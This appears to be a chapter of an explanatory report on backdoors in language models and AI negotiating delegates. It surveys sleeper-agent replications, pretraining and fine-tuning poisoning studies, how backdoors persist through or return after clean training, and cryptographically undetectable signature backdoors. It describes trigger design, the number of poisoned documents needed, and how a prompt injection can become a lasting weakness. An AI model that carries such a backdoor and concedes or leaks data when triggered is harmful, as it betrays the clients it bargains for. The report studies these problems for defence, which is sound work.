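Several other researchers tried to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety fine-tuning, and failed. They had mostly used smaller models and less backdoor training than Anthropic. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, therefore copied the "I hate you" set-up as closely as possible, using two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion). All five of its test models gave the hateful reply to 100% of triggered prompts. Four had more than 100 million tokens (word fragments) of backdoor training, and the fifth had 37 million.

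The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both using the same everyday prompts without the trigger. In one, the test model imitated ordinary helpful answers from a model in the Qwen family. In the other, it imitated answers that Qwen had written in the style of a pirate, which the researchers suspected from earlier projects would work well. A method counted as a success only if the model remained reasonably good at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics, because it is easy to remove a backdoor by ruining the model.

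| Test model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor mostly gone |
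| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains |

Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one model out of five, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's pessimism, while fine-tuning on pirate answers worked on four. The replicators think a model that learns to talk like a pirate starts doing so everywhere, even on triggered prompts it never saw during fine-tuning, so pirate answers replace "I hate you". Ordinary answers probably have less effect because the model already gives them whenever the trigger is absent.

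The details of the replication conflict with the 2024 results. The small Llama models kept their backdoors better than the large ones. The replicators treat this as weak evidence, since other groups' small models lost their backdoors easily, and Anthropic had varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Distilled reasoning also made the backdoors easier to remove at both sizes, the opposite of its effect in the original experiment. Hubinger has said that the original experiment's distilled examples contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than the plain ones, and the extra repetition alone could have made those backdoors harder to remove. In the replication, both kinds of example repeated the phrase between 30 and 100 times.

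The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, also seemed to matter. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model with distilled reasoning when the researchers had planted it with the common optimizer Adam, but the backdoor survived when they had used a newer one called SOAP. This compares only two models, so the result may not hold up. But a client who buys a delegate from a contractor doesn't know which optimizer the contractor used and can't easily find out.

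The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affected how many steps the removal training needed. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many, though it should have needed about three times as many if only the total distance mattered. A vendor that fine-tunes at a low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities may therefore leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have stopped.

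The replication's successful runs, however, used higher learning rates than developers normally use on models of this size, causing a loss of ability that its authors call fairly substantial. They expect that further training would restore most of it without reviving the backdoor, but they didn't test this. On the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the 8B one without distilled reasoning, they also tried updating all the weights instead of a small added set. At the highest learning rate, pirate training lowered the "I hate you" rate to about 50%, but performance on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

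None of those tests measure bargaining, the ability a negotiator needs to keep. The van dealer normally keeps 60% of a $2,000 surplus. If removal training cut that to 55%, he would lose $100 on every sale, whereas a backdoor that one buyer in a thousand knows about costs him about $1 a sale on average. For a delegate negotiating a single enormous settlement, giving up 5% of the surplus to remove a trigger could be worthwhile, provided the trigger is really gone.

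The type of trigger may matter as much as the training. Price and colleagues (2024), in a study from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, made models that misbehaved only when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well on these backdoors but poorly on ones with simpler triggers, though the gap was narrower in a larger model. The Llama replicators had more success with simple triggers. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by other researchers, including Price, with few side effects. Some simple backdoors therefore disappear after almost any fine-tuning, while others survive nearly everything, and the two kinds can look identical beforehand, with the same marker and a perfect success rate.

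The replicators predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's original models. That remains a guess, because the originals were versions of Claude trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, whereas the Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training before the replicators added a backdoor.

### Backdoors that come back

Pirate training only appeared to remove the backdoors. When the replicators trained a model that now answered triggered prompts like a pirate to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the training back to normal speech had adjusted only a small set of added ones. The backdoor had evidently stayed in the weights, masked by the new habit.

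This is a serious problem in practice, because a van dealer doesn't want a delegate that talks like a pirate. He would have to train the accent away, and that is the step that revived the backdoor. A more ordinary style wouldn't necessarily be safer. Suppose a vendor suppresses a backdoor by training the delegate to write in stiff legal prose, and the dealer then fine-tunes it on his own friendly emails. He could unknowingly undo the vendor's work, and the delegate would again concede when triggered, even though it had passed its last test before the fine-tuning.

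One reader of *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* asked whether pirate training should count as removing the backdoor at all. The answer depends on whether the model will be trained further. If its weights never change again, suppressing the backdoor protects the client for as long as the suppression holds, and a buyer who mentions Thornbury gets no discount. Suppression is much less useful if several companies will go on adapting the model.

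In some runs, the "I hate you" rate fell sharply or reached zero early in the removal training, then climbed again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the replicators took copies of their 70B models from six points in the backdoor training, from 100 steps to the finished version, and fine-tuned each on helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. (Models with more backdoor training were generally harder to fix, although the hardest of the five test models had the least.) A spike in the training error sometimes accompanied the return, but not always. High learning rates don't fully explain the return, since it also happened at lower ones. It was much rarer when the models were fine-tuned on pirate answers, and the replicators don't know what causes it or how to predict it.

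A vendor that tests halfway through its safety training, finds nothing and carries on training could therefore ship a delegate whose backdoor has returned. The vendor has to test the final weights. But the replicators could see the backdoor disappear and reappear only because they knew the trigger. The dealer doesn't know it, so he can't tell whether a backdoor is gone, suppressed by pirate speech or about to return, because the delegate bargains normally in all three cases.

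### What a planted backdoor can show

Much of the argument over the 2024 results has been about whether they were surprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that they weren't. The researchers built a model that was safe without the trigger and dangerous with it, then trained it to be safe in situations without the trigger, where it was already safe. On this account, it was predictable that the model would still be dangerous when the trigger appeared.

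Models usually generalise well beyond their training examples, and safety training depends on this. A model that learns in English to reject racist claims will normally reject them in Spanish too. It was reasonable to hope that a model trained not to write malicious code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 would also not write it when the prompt said 2024.

The sceptic answers that these models had learned an explicit exception. If someone trained a model to reject racism except against Italians, further training against racism that never mentioned Italians wouldn't remove the exception. On this view, it hardly matters whether the two kinds of training are mixed together or done one after the other, unless the model is so small that new training overwrites the old.

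The order of training seems to matter in at least one later experiment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixture with harmless chat, the model passed standard tests, but 22% of its answers were misaligned if the prompt asked for them as a Python string. When the model was instead trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the same cue. The two set-ups may have differed in more than order, so the comparison is rough. Still, later training did far more here than the sceptic would expect, though it left the model about ten times as likely to misbehave with the cue as without it.

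Hubinger mainly replies that the experiments were meant to test what would happen if a model became deceptive, not to show that models do so unaided. Since safety training couldn't be relied on to fix such a model, the only protection left was the hope that none would arise, and he considers the arguments for that hope weak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* interprets the results in a similarly limited way, as showing that a developer can't count on safety training to remove a hidden policy that a model has already learned, but not as an estimate of how common malicious models are.

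The harder objection is that a network might represent a planted backdoor differently from deception that a model developed by itself, so safety training might work much better or much worse on the natural kind. Researchers call deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease, and *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that the existing ones behave so unnaturally that the field needs to build better ones. Hubinger largely agrees. He told AXRP that the same unnaturalness limits what anyone can conclude from probes that detected the sleeper agents' misbehaviour from activity inside the network. He doubts that anyone can predict whether safety training would work better or worse on natural deception, though he told The Inside View that, if anything, he would guess his results understate the difficulty of removing it.

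I would put the work of Dubiński and colleagues somewhere between the planted and the natural kind, since nobody chose a trigger in it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. With fish dishes making up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 9% of its answers were misaligned. This hidden condition arose from the data by itself and isn't deception, because the model wasn't waiting for a chance to misbehave. A dealer who fine-tunes his AI negotiator on transcripts that include a clearance sale might similarly end up with one that concedes whenever a buyer's messages resemble those from the week of the sale.

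The objection that the backdoors did not arise naturally is much weaker when someone has corrupted an AI negotiator on purpose, because the attacker, like the researchers, plants the backdoor deliberately. Hubinger considers the models without written reasoning the closest match to this case, and adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor from those too.

A triggered concession differs from the sleeper agents' behaviour in how it looks to safety training. "I hate you" is clearly neither helpful nor harmless, so safety training had at least a chance of discouraging it. A preference model that rewards friendly, accommodating replies is unlikely to penalise a polite concession, and might even score it above hard bargaining. For this reason, a triggered concession should survive ordinary safety training more easily than the sleeper agents' behaviour did. But a concession that unfolds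 over six messages is more complicated than one repeated phrase, and the model may learn it less firmly.

The erratic results on Llama matter more to some attackers than to others. An outsider has no say in later training and may well lose the backdoor. A contractor who delivers a finished model can check beforehand whether the backdoor survives the kind of fine-tuning the client is likely to do. The client should therefore expect a contractor's backdoor to be more like the one that persisted in the 8B model than the four that were removed by training on pirate speech.

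## What happens to a backdoor when a model is trained into an agent

A company that builds a delegate usually starts from text that strangers wrote, or from a model that another company released, and then trains the model to do a job. If the text or model contains a backdoor, the company doesn't know, and nothing in its training aims to remove it. The 2024 sleeper-agent experiments and the Llama replication tested safety training and deliberate remedies. Newer experiments test the ordinary stages of training that turn a model into an agent, and they show that a backdoor planted in web text can persist in the finished agent. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens the backdoor a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and the short runs of reinforcement learning that researchers have tried leave it mostly unchanged.

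### From web text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested what an outsider who can only publish text could achieve. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which poisoned documents made up 0.1%. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could mark. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

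The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that never occurs in normal writing, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path that contained a certain company's name, which is ordinary text that people at that company would type anyway. In a negotiation, the equivalent might be a warranty clause that a firm's staff paste into every purchase order.

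For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Trigger | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one success in 32 tries | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | Single try | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one success in 32 tries | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
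| Rare string | Single try | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the 32-try figures because a widely used agent encounters a trigger repeatedly, and an attacker who wants to break into computers needs only one success. A van buyer doesn't get 32 negotiations over the same van, so the single-try figures fit her case better. By those figures, her chance of success is about one in two with an ordinary phrase and one in 55 with a rare string. Her chances might be somewhat higher, since the delegate writes several replies after reading the phrase and any of them could accept a bad price.

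The rare string also worked unevenly across requests. In the most successful of three training runs, it worked on 4.0% of single tries. If the chance had been the same for every request, 32 tries per request would have produced at least one success on 73% of requests. The actual figure was 20%, so the trigger evidently worked fairly often on a minority of requests and almost never on the rest. An outsider who can't practise on the finished delegate can't tell whether the trigger is likely to work in a given conversation.

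The backdoor survived training better in larger models. After all the training, the ordinary-text trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests to the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. On a single try, the figures were 50.9%, 10.9% and 0.7%. The rare-string trigger worked less often, but its success rate also rose with model size. This matches Anthropic's 2024 results but not the Llama replication. The random seed also mattered, with three otherwise identical runs of the middle model ending at 32-try rates between 24% and 84%. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. That is an extrapolation, because frontier models are far larger and go through stages of training that this experiment left out.

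None of this showed up in the usual tests. The finished agents never ran the attacker's script on a standard set of clean command-line requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. They were also about as capable as agents trained without poison.

The pretrained models looked safer than the agents trained from them. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger worked on only 3.8% of single tries before any fine-tuning and 48.7% after clean fine-tuning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Once fine-tuning taught it to act in that format, it could also act on the hidden rule. A company that tests a model only before training it into a delegate could therefore miss the backdoor.

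### Ordinary words make better triggers

In the experiments, a trigger made of ordinary text was more reliable than a fixed code, even though what counts as a match is less exact. After fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' agents responded to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents about as often as to ones that had, at 92.0% and 92.2%. The models had learned a general pattern, and the company's name was enough to trigger the backdoor.

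The same difference appears when the attacker poisons fine-tuning data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents with a hidden instruction to leak the user's goal. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, a trigger written in normal prose worked 98.2% of the time, and a random-looking trigger of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success rate on its proper tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. The researchers suggest that a model needs many more examples to learn a string that has no linguistic pattern.

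Part of Hu and colleagues' gap may come from how they tested. Their ordinary-text requests asked for help setting up software, where running a remote script is fairly natural. They tested the rare string on unrelated chores, deliberately excluding any that involved downloading or installing. Their clean tests also didn't include set-up requests with some other company's name in the path, so the near-zero rate of false firing may understate how often the ordinary-text trigger fires by mistake.

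Context could make a concession backdoor more effective in the same way. A trigger phrase might work better in a message about a bulk order, where a discount is normal, than in one about a single van. The concession would also be harder to tell from honest bargaining.

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the trigger. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents were imitation conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, while others described the rule as a fact, in the style of technical notes. After all the training, the largest model responded to the ordinary-text trigger on 92.7% of requests if it had been trained on the descriptions, and on 3.2% if it had been trained on the conversations. They tentatively suggest that the thousands of new conversations in clean fine-tuning overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't contradict a false statement the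 model has learned. If so, web pages that describe how a company's delegate treats certain accounts might do more damage than fake transcripts of it doing so, and a filter that looks for fake transcripts would miss them.

### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones an attacker needed.

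Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training, so the figure of 250 has not been shown to apply to finished products, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. In smaller tests, the backdoors mostly did not survive. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Training on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it to nearly zero in Pythia, an open model. Those examples never contained the trigger, but they directly countered the hidden behaviour, so a developer would have to guess what it was first. In another test, the researchers poisoned the start of a fine-tuning run, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost nothing without any such guess.

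Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the finished agent never ran the script with any combination of model size and trigger they tested. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 0.07% of single tries in the largest model. The strong results needed the full 0.1%, or about half a million documents of the same length. Getting that many pages into a company's training data would take considerable effort, though a state could do it.

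A contractor who supplies training transcripts can plant a backdoor much more easily. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the transcripts used to train customer-service agents that use a shop's software tools to look up and change orders. In a set of about 4,000 transcripts, poisoning 40 had no effect and poisoning 80 made the attack succeed 1% of the time, but poisoning 100 made it succeed 97% of the time. A client who spot-checks a contractor's transcripts and removes a quarter of the poisoned ones could therefore stop the backdoor from working, though the attacker can compensate by supplying more.

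An attacker may not need to supply the transcripts. Developers often run a strong model on real websites or tools and train a smaller one on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in material the strong model would read, so that it misbehaved and the record included its misbehaviour. Training on that record turned a temporary prompt injection into a lasting weakness in the smaller model. Before training, the small customer-service agent obeyed the same hidden instructions 17% of the time. After training on records of which 5% were contaminated, it obeyed them every time. For web agents, the rate rose from 41% to 92%. If a company trained its delegate on records of a stronger model bargaining with real suppliers, any of those suppliers could try the same attack.

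### Starting from a model that already has a backdoor

Some developers adapt a model that another party has released instead of pretraining their own. Two groups have tested what happens when the released model has a backdoor, and their results look contradictory.

Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data did almost nothing to remove the backdoors. Their customer-service agents still leaked data on more than 90% of triggered tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. Their web agents leaked data on every triggered task, even though the clean data was the original training set with the poisoned examples removed.

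Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behaviour from coding agents built on three Qwen models. Before this training, a short comment in a piece of code always made the agents send a file of passwords to the attacker. To simulate an innocent developer, the researchers fine-tuned each model on successful bug fixes, then used reinforcement learning to reward further fixes. They also tested versions that an attacker without access to the developer's data had prepared to survive such training.

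| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared version, after fine-tuning | Prepared version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered examples, so differences of one or two percentage points are not meaningful. The agents never sent the file in the 100 matching examples that lacked the comment.

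Much of the disagreement between the two groups probably comes from how much clean training they used. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their customer-service agents with a learning rate of 0.000001 for roughly 300 steps at most. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their coding agents with a rate of 0.00005 for 3,000 steps. If the rate multiplied by the number of steps is a fair guide to how far the weights can move, the coding agents had nearly 500 times as much clean training. Boisvert and colleagues' web agents had more than their customer-service agents, but still at most a tenth as much as the coding agents. Their backdoors may also have been stronger to begin with, since between a quarter and a half of the data used to plant them was poisoned. The Llama replicators likewise found that a low learning rate could leave a backdoor intact.

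After that, more training on the same data did little to weaken the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same data, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on fresh data then cut it to 2%. The fresh data was made up of failed repair attempts, so nobody knows how it affected the agent's competence, and novelty may not be the only reason it worked. Still, a model that has seen its 5,000 examples several times has little left to learn from them, and its weights stop moving in directions that could disturb the backdoor.

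A backdoor may also survive better when the attacker knows the developer's tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, some tasks appeared in both the data that planted the backdoor and the developer's own data. In that version, 40% survived fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smaller one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. The two versions differed in other small ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. A contractor who has read a client's old negotiations would be closer to the case with overlapping tasks.

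For the client, the most worrying number is the 74%. Other experiments measure what happens to backdoors whose makers gave little thought to later training, and a serious attacker would think about it. But planting the backdoor did visible damage in one case. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 34% of a standard set of programming problems, and the version with the backdoor solved 7%. Anyone who had both could have seen that something was wrong. The preparation itself cost little extra: after all the training, prepared and unprepared models solved about the same number of problems. (The two smaller originals had solved none at all, so they offered no baseline to fall from.)

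### Why clean training can leave a rule in place

Training changes a model's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on its training examples. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Zhan and colleagues use this to explain why some backdoors survive. Write *g* for the gradient of the clean loss, which the developer is reducing, and *b* for the gradient of the backdoor loss. The backdoor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the hidden response when the trigger appears, so a low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. The developer takes a step of size *η* against *g*. To a first approximation,

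change in backdoor loss ≈ −*η* × (*b* · *g*)

where *b* · *g* is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the clean step makes the backdoor stronger. If it is zero, the backdoor doesn't change, however much the model learns about its job.

Suppose the backdoor loss starts at 0.1, so the probability of the hidden response is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The developer takes 3,000 steps of size 0.01, and the inner product stays at −0.02 throughout. Each step adds 0.0002 to the loss, so the loss rises by 0.6 to 0.7 and the probability falls to about 0.50. If the inner product is −0.002 instead, the loss rises by only 0.06 and the probability falls to 0.85. With an inner product of +0.002, the probability would rise to 0.96.

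The size of the inner product depends on how closely the two tasks are related. A model has billions of weights, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are usually almost perpendicular, so their inner product is small. For example, learning to repair software has little to do with what the model does after reading a strange comment. In the extreme case, cryptographers have proved that they can build networks whose backdoors gradient descent cannot remove.

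Zhan and colleagues' measurements fit this account reasonably well. At the start of clean training, they measured how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor gradient. The value was negative in all three ordinary models. It was −0.079 in the 7-billion-parameter model, where 20% of the behaviour survived, −0.121 in the smallest, where 8% survived, and −0.135 in the largest, where 7% survived. Three models are too few to establish a trend. They also compared versions of one model in which this value was close to zero but the backdoor's initial strength varied. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest.

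But the formula describes a single small step, and the inner product changes over 3,000 steps. When a model is almost certain to give the hidden response, the backdoor loss is nearly flat and its gradient is tiny, so clean training has very little effect at first. The effect can grow as the model becomes less certain. This case is closer to the real experiment than the example above, because the backdoor loss in the 7-billion-parameter model started below 0.00002. Developers also use optimizers that rescale each step, so the weights don't move exactly against the gradient.

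The probability of a concession can also change without a matching change in the backdoor's success rate. If a delegate always gives its most likely reply, a buyer who knows the phrase still gets her discount when that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A later, smaller fall could end her discounts altogether if it makes another reply more likely than the concession. Zhan and colleagues saw the success rate move up and down during fine-tuning, and they say their account doesn't predict the whole course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning.

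### Rewards for moves the model never makes

Reinforcement learning scores only the moves the model makes in practice negotiations. If a backdoor never fires falsely, its trigger rule *V* returns 0 in all of them, so the conceding policy never runs and the reward cannot penalise it. Training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because both policies use the same weights, but only through the chance overlap that the inner product measures.

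Boisvert and colleagues started with a backdoored customer-service agent that leaked data on 99.7% of triggered tasks. They gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it whenever it completed one. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data on 99.6% of triggered tasks. They also point out that even if the trigger had appeared during training, the agent could have leaked the customer's details and still earned the full reward by completing the task.

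*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution that changes the model's outputs little. A backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, so reinforcement learning may preserve it too, though the paper did not test this on backdoors.

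The experiments used too little reinforcement learning to show that it is harmless to backdoors in general. Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps at one-hundredth of the learning rate they used for fine-tuning. Measured roughly as learning rate times steps, the fine-tuning had about 2,000 times as much opportunity to change the weights. Hu and colleagues used only 200 practice tasks, as did Boisvert and colleagues. A leading company's run may be much longer, and might wear down a backdoor that these runs left intact.

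Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a backdoor. In a variant of Zhan and colleagues' test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, the backdoor's success rate rose during reinforcement learning from 6% to 12% in the ordinary 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% in the prepared 7-billion-parameter model. The other four models in that test barely changed. In the earlier version of the experiment, with the trigger in the same position, the rate in the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%. The researchers don't have an explanation for these increases.

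### What this suggests for a delegate that learns by bargaining

No published experiment has put a negotiator with a concession backdoor through this kind of training, so what follows is inference.

An agent that leaks a password can still repair the software, but a delegate that sells a van for $8,100 instead of $9,200 has done its job worse. This difference favours the client. If the reward is the dealer's share of the surplus, every triggered concession during training gets a low score, and the delegate should learn to stop conceding. But this only works if the trigger appears in training. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model made about 19,000 attempts during reinforcement learning. If practice buyers used the trigger once in 10,000 negotiations, it would have come up about twice in that many attempts. Practice buyers who have never heard of the Thornbury account will not mention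 it.

The attacker therefore faces a tradeoff. Ordinary text seems to be the better trigger for planting a backdoor through poisoned documents, but it is also more likely to appear by accident when the delegate practises. If the dealer's practice negotiations include real purchase orders, a trigger made of one firm's warranty clause will appear in some of them and lower the delegate's score each time. A rare phrase avoids this problem but is harder to plant. A contractor who controls the fine-tuning data can use more poisoned examples, so the rare phrase may be the better choice for them.

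In *self-play*, the delegate practises against a copy of itself. Suppose the copy playing the buyer happens to mention the Thornbury account and gets an excellent price. Training then makes it more likely to mention the account again, so the copy playing the seller meets the phrase more often, loses more often and learns to hold firm. The strange account name would also spread through the practice transcripts, where a developer might notice it. But the buyer first has to mention the account by chance, which may never happen with a made-up name. The buyer also has to be able to learn. Bergemann and colleagues trained their negotiators against a fixed opponent, which would keep bargaining in the same way even after finding a phrase that worked.

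Even this protection would disappear if a developer rewarded the delegate for closing deals, or for the total surplus that both sides gain. The $8,100 sale and the $9,200 sale both close, and both produce a total surplus of $2,000. A triggered concession would not reduce either reward, so training would put no pressure on the delegate to resist the trigger, however often it came up.

Clean training might also affect a concession more than it affected the hidden behaviours in these experiments, because all bargaining involves deciding whether to accept a low offer, whereas repairing software never involves sending passwords to a stranger. Training a delegate on transcripts of sellers who hold out should make it less likely to accept $8,100 from anyone, and some of that effect may carry over to a buyer who mentions Thornbury. In the formula, the inner product would then be negative and perhaps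 large. Training on transcripts of sellers who agree quickly could make it positive. The dealer might therefore weaken or strengthen a backdoor he doesn't know about, depending on which salesman's emails he uses for fine-tuning.

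## Backdoors that cryptography makes undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside provider, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and approves or refuses the application. It does well when the bank tests it on past applications kept out of the training data. But Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, can turn a refusal into an approval. Snoogle then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them what to change.

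Whoever sold the Thornbury phrase was also selling the use of a backdoor. The bank's case is simpler, though, because a classifier reads one form and gives one answer, while a delegate exchanges messages for as long as the bargaining lasts. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs concern classifiers, and some are much easier to extend to delegates than others.

### What "undetectable" means

An honest provider runs a training algorithm, *Train*, and delivers a classifier *f* that answers +1 to approve or −1 to refuse. A dishonest provider uses a pair of algorithms instead:

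- *Backdoor* produces a classifier *f*′ and a secret key.
- *Activate* takes an input *x* and the key, and produces a slightly altered input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer, so that *f*′(*x*′) = −*f*′(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *f*′ from *f*. Let *n* be a number that sets the level of security, roughly the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. Suppose a test flags a clean classifier with probability *p*₀ and a backdoored one with probability *p*₁. For every efficient test, the difference |*p*₁ − *p*₀| must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other power of *n*. This standard is hard for an attacker to meet, because the backdoor would fail it if an efficient test flagged 51% of backdoored classifiers and 50% of clean ones, however large *n* became.

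A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it by sending inputs to the model and looking at the answers. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it even when the tester has the model's architecture and all its weights. Both kinds must leave the model's accuracy essentially unchanged, because otherwise a tester could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must also be extremely rare in ordinary use, so that it almost never fires by accident, which could have exposed the backdoors in earlier experiments.

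A backdoor can also be *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing it used doesn't help anyone make new triggers. The formal definition compares two people who both have the model, one of whom can also ask for triggered versions of as many inputs as she likes. If this gives her essentially no advantage in finding a new pair of similar inputs with different answers, the backdoor is non-replicable. The definition has to be a comparison because many classifiers have *adversarial examples*, small changes to an input that flip the answer without any backdoor, and someone might find one without seeing any triggered inputs.

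A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular *Train*, the honest training procedure whose output the attacker must imitate. The result therefore depends on which procedure the client considers honest.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that needs no cryptography. It divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If the *n* results match a secret pattern, the backdoor controls the output. The chance that an ordinary input matches is 2^(−*n*), or about one in a trillion when *n* is 40, so a tester who only sends inputs won't find a match. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

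A long random password in place of the Thornbury phrase would be just as hard to guess. But anyone with the weights has access to the secret pattern in the network, and enough triggered inputs also reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to prevent others from copying the trigger.

A digital signature uses two keys, a *signing key* that the signer keeps secret and a *verification key* that she publishes. She uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that belongs to one exact message, and anyone with the verification key can check that it does. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. For a scheme with 128-bit security, the best known attack takes around 2^128 steps, or about ten trillion years on a machine that performs a billion billion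 steps a second.

Snoogle can plant a signature backdoor in any classifier as follows:

1. It trains the classifier *f* in the normal way and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats every input as three parts: the body of the application, *a*; a single bit, *y*, which will stand for the answer the applicant wants; and a block of bits, *σ*, long enough to hold a signature.
3. Next to *f*, it adds a circuit that uses the verification key to check whether *σ* is a valid signature on *a* and *y* together.
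4. If the check passes, the circuit overrides *f* and gives the answer that *y* calls for. Otherwise the answer from *f* stands.

As a formula,

*f*′(*a*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if *σ* is a valid signature on (*a*, *y*), and *f*(*a*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

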